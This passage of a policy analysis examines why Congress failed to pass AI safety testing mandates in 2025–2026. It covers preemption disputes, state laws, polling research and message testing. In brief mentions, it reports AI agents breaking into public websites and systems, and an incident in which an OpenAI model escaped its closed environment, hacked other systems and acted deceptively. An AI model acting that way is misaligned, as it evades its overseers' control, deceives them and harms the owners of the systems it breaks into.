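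Some of the strongest criticism came from people who wanted AI rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding state laws.

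Opposing federal preemption of state laws is reasonable if the federal rules are weak. If a state required outside testing and a new federal law replaced that requirement with a duty to publish a safety plan, developers in that state would have fewer obligations than before, even though Congress had passed an AI safety law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

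Preemption drove away Democrats and safety groups, but leaving it out didn't get a bill passed either, because the Republicans who controlled the floor didn't support a bill without it. Warner described his bill as "pared down as possible", and Cruz complained, among other things, that a federal standard must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also left preemption out and had waited a year for a vote.

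The dispute over preemption probably did more to stop a compromise than any other disagreement over what a bill should contain. It was largely separate from the question of testing, since someone could want very strict federal tests and oppose preemption, or want no tests and support it. A poll showing that 80% of voters favor testing would therefore not have helped negotiators settle it.

### Who would test, and who could say no?

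Even supporters of testing had quite different laws in mind.

| Proposal | Who would test or check the models | What would happen to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No release unless they took part, and daily fines |
| Trump's June order | Federal agencies | Nothing if they declined |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Developers and auditors | Fines of up to $1 million a day for violations |
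| Senate draft | Still in dispute | Government could block a release, subject to appeal in court |
| Warner's bill | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards |
| White House Accord | Companies and auditors they hire | No legal penalty in the accord |

The disagreement crossed party lines. Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release, while Thom Tillis, also a Republican, wanted the industry to design its own rules first and perhaps a form of certification. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department in charge so that its work would be visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

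Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He may sincerely worry that officials might block a model for political reasons. The objection would also suit someone who wants the government to block very few models, since a court case can take months. His own draft would have let the government block a release, so he did not oppose that power entirely.

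*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes a similar split over a simpler idea, a kill switch. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the switch, while Lieu and Moran wanted the government to be able to order a shutdown. Kennedy thought his narrow bill was the only feasible one and that a broader AI law would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too.

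Legislators often settle disagreements like these when they have a strong reason to. The Senate talks seemed to have momentum but stalled 19 days later, which is little time to design a new federal testing system. The details alone might not have prevented an agreement if leaders had kept the negotiators working through October.

### What did the companies want?

In September 2026, several AI industry leaders were publicly asking for regulation. That doesn't fit very well with the simplest lobbying explanation, that AI companies told Congress not to regulate them and Congress obeyed. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the leaders' warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Trump mocked them for wanting rules that he thought would bankrupt them.

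More plausibly, a company could support a federal law in general while working to keep it mild and have it replace stricter state laws. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, whose draft included preemption of state laws. But the draft also included the power to block releases, which a company would be unlikely to request if it only wanted to avoid oversight.

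We know lobbyists took part in the talks because one of them described the Senate draft to Reuters, but we don't know what they asked for or which terms they changed. The anonymous blog post gives one possible example of private influence. It reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for its executive order on May 21 after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned Trump about even voluntary reviews. Trump signed an order with voluntary reviews less than two weeks later, so the warning at most delayed the order, unless it also led to stronger terms being cut.

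The industry's election spending may also have made some members nervous. But it can't explain why Johnson and Trump opposed regulation, since they did so openly and seemed to need no persuading.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, questioned whether voluntary promises would last, asking if companies preparing for the largest stock market debuts in history would restrain themselves at the expense of the share price. His argument supports a mandate and suggests why companies might resist one, but it doesn't show that their resistance is why Congress hasn't passed it.

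### Did weak voter pressure matter?

Leaders behaved as if voters would not punish them over AI safety. Seven weeks before an election, Johnson said that AI companies didn't need the government to tell them to slow down, and the president called the whole subject a hoax. Politicians who fear an issue usually promise a bill, even if they hope it will fail. Congressional staff gave Punchbowl News a similar view of voters in April.

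On September 16, the House passed a bill about data centers' effect on energy costs, according to Broadband Breakfast. So the House found time for an AI-related bill on an issue that voters were angry about, but under the same Speaker and with the same recess approaching, it did not find time for any of the 11 AI-related bills that committees had approved over the summer.

This is probably the best evidence that voter pressure made a difference. But the data center bill also threatened the industry much less than a testing mandate would, because it only required state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. Republicans may have voted for it because it was harmless. It also suggests that Congress can respond to strong public pressure by voting on a weak bill.

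Other obstacles would have been enough to stop a mandate even if voters had cared more. A Speaker who believed that regulation would hand the lead to China might have accepted the loss of a few seats. Greater public concern also would not have settled what Cruz and Cantwell should do about state laws. But each of these obstacles was easier to leave in place because nobody expected to lose an election over it. Weak voter pressure is therefore best understood as helping the other obstacles last, and we can't tell from the record how much stronger it would have had to be to overcome them.

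A series of alarming events got Congress's attention in September. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence, and AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. Solender notes that the parties most often work together in response to crises, citing the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 gun safety law. Warner said every member he had met, from either party, thought Congress needed to act, but it left town without doing so. Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election.

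### What January 2027 will change

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, which removes the obstacle with the clearest evidence. They will choose the Speaker, the committee chairs and the bills that reach the floor. With 259 House seats, they could pass a testing mandate there without Republican votes. They could also hold a roll call, which would show voters for the first time where each member stands.

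Cantwell, who has called for independent testing, would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee. Before the election, Lieu privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Committees led by Democrats could demand to see the administration's private review framework and ask the six companies whether they hired their auditors on time.

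A testing mandate will need 60 votes in the Senate unless senators change their rules. Democrats will have 54 seats, so they will need six Republicans. Hawley is an obvious candidate. Cruz and Thune might be open to it, since they negotiated a draft that included a power to block releases, but they would probably ask for preemption in return.

Trump will also still be president and can veto a mandate. To override him, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators, assuming everyone voted and no Democrat defected. He could change his mind. His AI task force had 120 days from early October to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so its report is due around the beginning of February. The article's title doesn't suggest that the task force will recommend a mandate.

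Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act and the others will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will also have to settle their disagreement about preemption. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, although some House Democrats disliked her bill because it overrode state laws.

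## Do popular policies fail because voters pay little attention to them?

Popular policies fail more often when voters pay little attention to them, but attention doesn't guarantee success, and some popular laws pass without it. Background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate a few months after a school massacre had made guns a central issue in national politics. Three states have passed AI safety laws even though very few voters name AI as an important issue. But those laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required tests.

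### How often majorities get their way

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. A national poll includes too few people from a state like Wyoming to measure opinion there directly, so they used national polls to estimate how opinion varied between states and demographic groups, then weighted the results to match each state's population. For each policy, they checked whether the state's law matched what most of its residents wanted.

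State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, no more often than chance, yet states were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it. Both can be true if legislators respond to public opinion but require far more than a majority. Suppose that support for a policy ranges from 51% in one state to 80% in another, and that only states with more than 70% support adopt it. Opinion then predicts perfectly which states have the policy, even though every state with 70% support or less lacks a policy that most of its residents want.

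Lax and Phillips found that law matched public opinion more often on salient issues, and that salience was one of the largest influences on whether the two matched. They measured salience by news coverage, which is not quite the same as voters' attention. Newspapers also write more about a policy when legislators are about to change it, so some of the coverage may be a result of political action rather than a cause.

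Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirmed the mismatch with newer data but found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were also more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was large, which should help a testing mandate. In a student thesis on state policies from 2018 to 2022, Persano found that opinion had the most influence on prominent moral issues such as abortion and guns, but that several obscure technical policies matched majority opinion better. However, Persano counts Medicaid expansion as obscure, which seems odd after a decade of public argument about it.

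Individual legislators' votes match majority opinion more often than laws do. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority of the public 66% of the time. Part of the difference probably comes from bills that never reach a vote. When leaders keep a popular bill off the floor, as they did with the federal testing bills, the public doesn't get the policy, but no legislator has voted against it.

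### Do only rich people's opinions count?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, analyzed 1,779 proposed policy changes that national polls had asked about between 1981 and 2002. Gilens had checked whether the government made each change within four years. They reported that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

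Gilens and Page also compared the views of people in the middle of the income distribution with those of people near the top. The government made about 45% of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only 18% of those that one in five supported. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups, the views of people with average incomes made almost no difference to whether a policy changed.

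Critics replied that this matters less than it seems, because rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%.

Opposition from rich voters is unlikely to be holding back AI safety testing. Only 4% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies poll opposed the White House's plan, so even if all of them had been in the richest tenth of the sample, they would have made up 40% of that tenth. The 43% figure is more relevant, because it means that proposals with overwhelming support still fail more often than they succeed. Congress's failure to pass a testing mandate may therefore not need a special explanation.

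### Who would pay for the tests?

James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, thought the politics of a law depended on who would pay for it and who would benefit. A testing mandate would spread its benefits across the public and concentrate its costs on a handful of companies. Suppose it cost five developers $100 million a year each and was worth $5 a year to each of 260 million adults. The benefits would total $1.3 billion a year and the costs $500 million, but hardly anyone would write to a senator over $5, while each company could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists.

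Wilson thought such laws could still pass when a "policy entrepreneur" made the public angry enough, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader played this role before Congress passed an auto safety law in 1966. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked carmakers for selling dangerous cars, and the news that General Motors had hired detectives to follow him helped his cause.

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2012) similarly concludes that business has less power over an issue the more the public cares about it. The book is about who controls corporations, including the rules for hostile takeovers, a subject most voters never think about. Officials tend to defer to executives on such issues because the executives know the subject. The same could easily happen with AI testing, since many of the people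 who know how to test advanced models work for companies that make them.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that because public attention is limited, voters can influence policy on only a few issues, and only when the government thinks they are watching. But he thinks business's advantage on issues that get little public attention depends partly on companies agreeing with one another, and that American business has become more divided.

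A united business lobby can also lose. According to American Affairs, Mark A. Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that it tended to lose unless the public was on its side. This is apparently because the issues that unite companies are often ones that voters notice. AI companies have been divided over safety laws, so they have lacked the usual business advantage of unity, but they have still had the advantage of low voter attention.

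### Background checks for gun buyers

The closest parallel to AI safety testing is probably background checks for gun buyers. Both policies require a check before a company or person supplies something dangerous, and both are very popular in polls. In 2013, about 90% of Americans wanted checks on all gun buyers, while federal law required them only for sales by licensed dealers. That April, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut, the Senate voted on extending checks to gun shows and online sales. Senators favored the proposal 54 to 46, but it failed because it needed 60 votes.

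Public inattention can't explain that defeat, since few policy debates have had a larger audience. Attention may well have helped the proposal get a vote and win a majority. But the Senate's 60-vote threshold let a minority block it, and because every state has two senators regardless of population, rural states where many people own guns have extra weight.

In November 2016, Maine voters rejected a measure to require background checks on most private gun sales, with 48% in favor. Nevada voters passed a similar measure with just over 50%, a margin of about 10,000 votes out of more than a million. Supporters outspent opponents in both states.

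These results are about 40 points worse than the national polls suggest. Maine and Nevada have many gun owners, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Voters were now judging a specific law rather than a general idea, and opponents had spent months warning about its details, such as that lending a gun to a friend could be illegal.

One detail also kept the state from enforcing Nevada's winning measure. The measure sent dealers to the FBI rather than the state for the new checks, and the FBI refused to run them. The legislature had to replace the law in 2019. A testing mandate could fail in the same way if it assigned the tests to an agency that was understaffed or unwilling to do them.

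### Strong feelings and political activity

*The Attitude-Action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) found that Americans who supported requiring a police permit to buy a gun felt slightly more strongly about the issue than opponents did. The study was testing a common explanation for why popular gun laws fail, which was that opponents were fewer but felt more strongly.

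Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox* describes a 2011 repeat of the study in which 57% favored permits and 43% opposed them. Supporters again said they felt more strongly. But opponents were more likely to say that a congressional candidate's position on permits mattered to their vote, and 13% of them had both contacted a public official and given money to an organization concerned with the issue, compared with 3% of supporters.

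In a group of 1,000 adults with these views, about 56 opponents and 17 supporters would have done both. A legislator who judged public opinion by the most active people would think opponents of permits outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. Washington Monthly also reports that the gap between the two sides was larger in 2011 than in 1978.

Part of the reason is that opponents are better organized. Among opponents who had both written and given money, 34% belonged to the National Rifle Association, compared with 4% of other opponents. The association tells its members when a bill is coming up and whom to call. Supporters who hear about the bill on the news have to find out whom to call on their own.

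How active each side was doesn't fully explain the Senate's vote on background checks. If 90% of people supported the checks and 10% opposed them, and each side were as active as in the 2011 study, the most active supporters would outnumber the most active opponents by 27 to 13 in every 1,000 adults. Either opponents were even more active than that, or they had more influence in the states whose senators were undecided, or real support was well below 90%. The results in Maine and Nevada suggest that lower support is at least part of the explanation.

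### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI safety testing has no large group of opponents comparable to gun owners. Tens of millions of Americans own guns, and many of them see a new gun law as a restriction on themselves. A testing mandate would require nothing from people who use chatbots, though they might wait longer for new models. Few people strongly oppose testing, and the industry's super PACs have plenty of money but no mass membership to call Congress.

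The parties are also less firmly divided over AI than over guns. By 2013, Democratic and Republican politicians had been fighting over guns for decades. *What Americans Think About Gun Control*, which uses surveys from 1972 to 2016, found that the public was less polarized than its leaders and that the leaders' polarization better explained gridlock. Hawley and Blumenthal's joint bill on AI testing would be unlikely if the parties were as divided over AI.

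These differences make a testing mandate look easier to pass than a gun law, but supporters of testing lack some advantages that supporters of gun control had. After the 2013 vote on background checks, anyone could look up how a senator had voted, whereas Congress has not held a recorded vote on an AI testing mandate. Americans had also discussed gun laws for most of their lives, and support still shrank badly during the campaigns in Maine and Nevada. Support for AI safety testing has not faced such a campaign, so it could shrink too.

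### California's veto

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, came closer than any other bill to putting a testing mandate into state law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release it. The bill also required yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down.

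SB 1047 was a fairly strong testing mandate, although developers would have done the testing themselves and the state would have had to go to court to enforce it. It was also popular. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) asked 800 likely voters about a proposal that closely matched the bill. Of all those surveyed, 77% supported it and 55% supported it strongly. Support was 73% among Republicans and 82% among Democrats, and overall support rose to 82% after voters heard more about the bill.

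In contrast, a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting SB 1047, found that only 28% of voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The Chamber described the bill to them as creating a new state agency and threatening small startups with large fines. This wording was heavily slanted, but campaign ads are too. Respondents had evidently heard too little about the bill to reject a hostile description of it.

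Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could miss a smaller model deployed in a dangerous setting. Large technology companies had also lobbied against it. Newsom had little to fear from the state's voters, because term limits prevented him from running for governor again. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote, but it had not overridden one in more than 40 years.

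### What the state laws actually require

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on their report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks, including the extent to which outsiders took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't require models to pass any test.

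New York weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after the legislature passed it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed the ban on risky releases and the requirement for an outside audit. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and mostly copies California's, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

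In July 2026 Illinois passed a similar law that also requires yearly audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits will begin in 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own published plan, not whether its models are safe.

| Bill or law | Testing before release | Outside audit | Can it stop a release over safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Required | Yearly | Yes |
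| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | The developer publishes its own plan | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The developer publishes its own plan | None | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026 | The developer publishes its own plan | Yearly, against that plan | No |

A company can obey the three laws and still release a dangerous model. Suppose its plan is to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and have a committee consider the answers. One model gives useful instructions in 150 of its answers. The committee considers them, and the company publishes a summary and releases the model. An Illinois auditor would find that the company had done everything it promised. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, makes the same criticism of it in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty,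 2026).

The laws may also reward vague plans, since a vague promise is hard to break. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that some companies write in their existing plans only that they "may" consult outside experts. Still, the laws give the public information it would not otherwise have and make it riskier for a company to drop a clear safety commitment when a rival is about to launch.

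### Why these laws passed quietly

Low public attention can't explain why Newsom vetoed one of Wiener's bills and signed the other, because voters ranked AI low among their priorities in both years. The most important difference was what the bills required. The experts' report also gave Newsom a reason to sign a new bill, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Organized groups did much of the work that voters might otherwise have done. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's three sponsors. Groups like these can draft a bill, find witnesses and keep asking legislators about it even if the public isn't following the debate.

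The laws also required little that leading companies weren't already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 turns practices that major companies already claim to follow into legal duties. This roughly matches Culpepper's theory, which would predict that when few voters are paying attention, a safety law can pass, but the companies it regulates have a lot of influence over its contents. The changes to New York's law fit the theory especially well, and NYU Stern's center attributes the loss of the audit to heavy industry influence.

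Illinois fits less well. Several technology trade groups opposed the audit requirement because no certified auditors or agreed standards existed yet, but Dougherty reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most affected, supported the bill. The state House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Legislators apparently saw little political risk in an AI safety law once the industry had split.

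### The 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation suffered their clearest defeat in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The ban would originally have lasted ten years. To satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills, Ted Cruz made compliance a condition of receiving certain federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

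The ban came close to surviving, despite the lopsided result. Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and musicians' voices. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz thought this version could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. She joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole ban, and the Senate voted on their proposal after four in the morning.

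Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove the ban. Once it was clear that they had enough votes, other Republicans had little reason to vote for an unpopular provision that was about to be removed anyway. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep it. The vote therefore does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

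The Senate's vote matched public opinion, since 59% of voters opposed the ban in Common Sense Media's poll. But organized opponents probably influenced senators more directly than ordinary voters did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among those who objected. These officials were defending their own states' power to make laws. Axios reports that Cruz's decision to link the ban to broadband money backfired, because groups warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion fund. A senator could therefore vote against the ban to protect rural internet access without having any view on AI.

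Some voters did get involved. Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* describes how the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. The article attributes the ban's defeat to a part of the Republican Party that had come to distrust those companies. These people could be an issue public, but their issue was the technology industry's power, not testing. The Senate debate was also mostly about children, deepfakes and musicians.

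### Is it easier to block a law than to pass one?

A bill's opponents have an advantage because they need to win only once. Suppose a popular bill has to get past a committee, the leadership, the House, the Senate and the president, and has an 80% chance at each of the five steps. Its chance of becoming law is about 33%, so opponents would stop it about two times out of three, even though they would probably lose at any given step.

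The same advantage helped the public in July 2025. Opponents of the ban wanted Congress to leave existing state laws alone, so they only had to stop one provision at one point, while supporters of a federal testing mandate have to succeed at every point. Public opinion therefore seems to block AI measures more easily than it enacts them, but mainly because blocking is easier for any side. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the same advantage worked against a bill that most Californians supported.

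Officials can also pursue a blocked policy by other means. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to identify state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge. The Associated Press notes that states with such laws could lose broadband funding under the order, much as they could have under Cruz's plan. The order didn't need a Senate vote, but it was weaker than the ban would have been, since a president can't simply repeal state laws. New York and Illinois finalized their AI laws in 2026.

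### Is high salience necessary or sufficient?

A popular policy can become law without much attention from voters, as the three state AI laws did, and it can fail even when voters pay close attention, as background checks did in the Senate. Attention can also give opponents a chance to change people's minds. Culpepper describes a Swiss referendum on an inheritance tax, in which united business groups persuaded many voters that the tax would kill small firms and helped turn opinion against it.

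But public attention may matter more for a strong testing mandate than for AI safety laws in general. The three state laws passed only in forms that at least some leading developers could accept, and none of them lets the government keep a dangerous model off the market. No state has yet passed a law granting that power over the objections of a united industry.

Medicare shows that a major law can overcome strong organized opposition even if few voters name it as their main concern. The American Medical Association fought Medicare, but the president supported it and his party held two-thirds of the seats in both chambers of Congress.

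## Would making AI safety a bigger election issue help a testing mandate pass?

More public attention would probably help a testing mandate get a vote in Congress, but it could also divide the parties, and a mandate needs votes from both. Keeping public attention low has not produced a mandate either. AI became a higher priority for Americans in the fall of 2026, but there is little sign that many of them were thinking of safety tests.

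### The case for keeping it quiet

In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argues that advocates should keep rules that need precise wording out of election politics for as long as they can. He expects voters to notice soon that AI is important without seeing clearly what it does. Its benefits, such as faster drug discovery, will reach people slowly, and few will credit AI for them. Some of its worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, may give no warning, while lost jobs are much easier to see.

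If AI safety becomes a bigger election issue, Leicht expects politicians to attach it to whatever they already campaign on. His examples include Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations who now wants to pause AI development, and Josh Hawley, a longtime critic of big technology companies who now attacks AI developers. Support for an AI law would then depend on how people feel about the economy or the technology industry. A rise in unemployment could help a bill pass even if AI hadn't caused the rise.

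Public attention therefore gives AI policy more political force but makes it less precise, and Leicht accepts that tradeoff for some aims. Congress would never approve large payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI without public attention, and an angry public can stop a bill without being precise. But he thinks rules for the most advanced models may do more harm than good if legislators get the details wrong. One of his worries is that heavy-handed rules would lead developers to use their best models internally instead of releasing them. A testing mandate could easily encourage this, because a law that requires tests only before release would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

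He admits that his plan would delay the public's say on AI, which troubles him. But he thinks elected officials are entitled to try a solution first and let voters judge the result.

Other critics of Leicht argue that companies will spend heavily to avoid any regulation, so advocates have no choice but to stir up the public. Leicht calls this a rational reaction and warns the industry that if it refuses to compromise now, its opponents will turn to populists who would write much worse laws. His answer weakens his own case a little, because companies have a reason to compromise quietly only if they believe someone could otherwise rouse the public against them.

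### The case for public pressure

The blogger Eth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that politicians pay more attention to voters and less to donors when an issue has more influence on how people vote. Suppose a senator's largest donors oppose a testing mandate, while most of her constituents support one but choose candidates based on prices. She can side with the donors without losing votes. But if 3% of voters would switch sides over the mandate, she has to consider whether the donors' money could win back that many.

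Eth also expected Public First and Leading the Future to make AI a bigger election issue just by fighting each other. Since their ads mostly avoided AI, any such effect must have come from news coverage of their spending.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that, in Washington, keeping AI out of public attention favored rapid development with few rules.

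Leicht also fears that a popular movement would take up so many causes that it would drop the worst dangers from its agenda. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* replies that human extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so that issue may need allies to get any attention. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will address AI regardless, and that whichever organized groups take part will shape the law. The movement is still small, and a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people.

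The two sides differ mostly about how well quiet negotiation works. Suppose a public campaign would raise the chance of some AI law to 40%, with a one-in-four chance that the law contains sound tests. The chance of a sound testing mandate would then be 10%. If quiet negotiation also had a 10% chance of producing one, the campaign would leave supporters of testing no better off. If negotiation had only a 2% chance, the campaign would make a sound mandate five times as likely. Leicht would add that a bad law can be worse than none, for example if it overrides stricter state rules.

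### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Quiet negotiation has a poor record of getting testing required. While few voters were paying attention to AI, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill never got a vote, and the three state AI safety laws passed without requiring tests. Those laws are the kind of compromise Leicht recommends, and they may still be useful.

Public pressure has been better at blocking proposals than at getting them passed. Leicht himself points to the defeat of the ban on state AI laws, which united opponents ranging from artists in Nashville to people who fear that AI will kill everyone. They only had to agree on opposing the ban, and he notes that the coalition began to split over what Congress should do instead. The Senate talks of September 2026 also stalled, partly over state laws. But that dispute had already divided House members in June, before the public alarm, so we can't blame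 it on publicity.

The midterm campaign looked much as Leicht would have predicted. According to Bove (2026), Democrats were already counting on both affordability concerns and the AI backlash in June, and many of their ads that fall were about data centers. GZERO Media reported that Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group had expected AI to be "background music" in the campaign.

Still, some politicians responded to the alarm with a specific demand. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called in September for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models also became public that month. Hawley, Leicht's example of a politician with an old quarrel, cosponsored one of the clearest testing mandates in Congress.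 Leicht seems right about how most politicians treat a prominent issue, but the record gives little support to his hope that they will make good decisions about testing if the public leaves them alone.

### Which messages make people want to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction). Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a top rating.

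Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children also did well and were the most consistent, while those about weapons had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups.

These results are awkward for supporters of a testing mandate because it would do nothing for jobs. Testing could protect children if the law covered how chatbots behave toward them. A mandate may best address concerns about weapons, since testers already check whether a model would help someone build one.

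The method also ranks the 18 messages only against one another, so one would have come last whether all of them moved people or none did. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to measuring action. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy, and others read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign a petition on Change.org.

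The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a safety campaign, raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The other two statements lowered willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is too broad, because they found no significant reduction from the pessimistic statement.

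About 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views. A campaign for AI safety testing would probably have to repeat its message many times, and it should not assume that people who say they will act will do so.

The research firm Engagious tried leading people from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. The script that worked began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to an AI system that had recently escaped its developer's control,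 and then to possible catastrophes. It ended with six policies, including Energy Department testing of AI systems for risks.

In the first round, in July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its claims about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident (named after a company that hosts AI models), in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Participants stopped dismissing catastrophe as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

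Engagious gives no scores or number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not be the only reason the script worked better. It also reports that its script of arguments for AI was unconvincing, but a real opponent might write a better one. For example, an opponent could argue that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, which already worried some of the conservative men.

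Participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". A campaign for a testing mandate might therefore do better to describe the tests than to argue about whether AI could end the world. But the script presented testing alongside five other policies, including more local control over data centers, so we can't tell whether testing would hold people's attention by itself.

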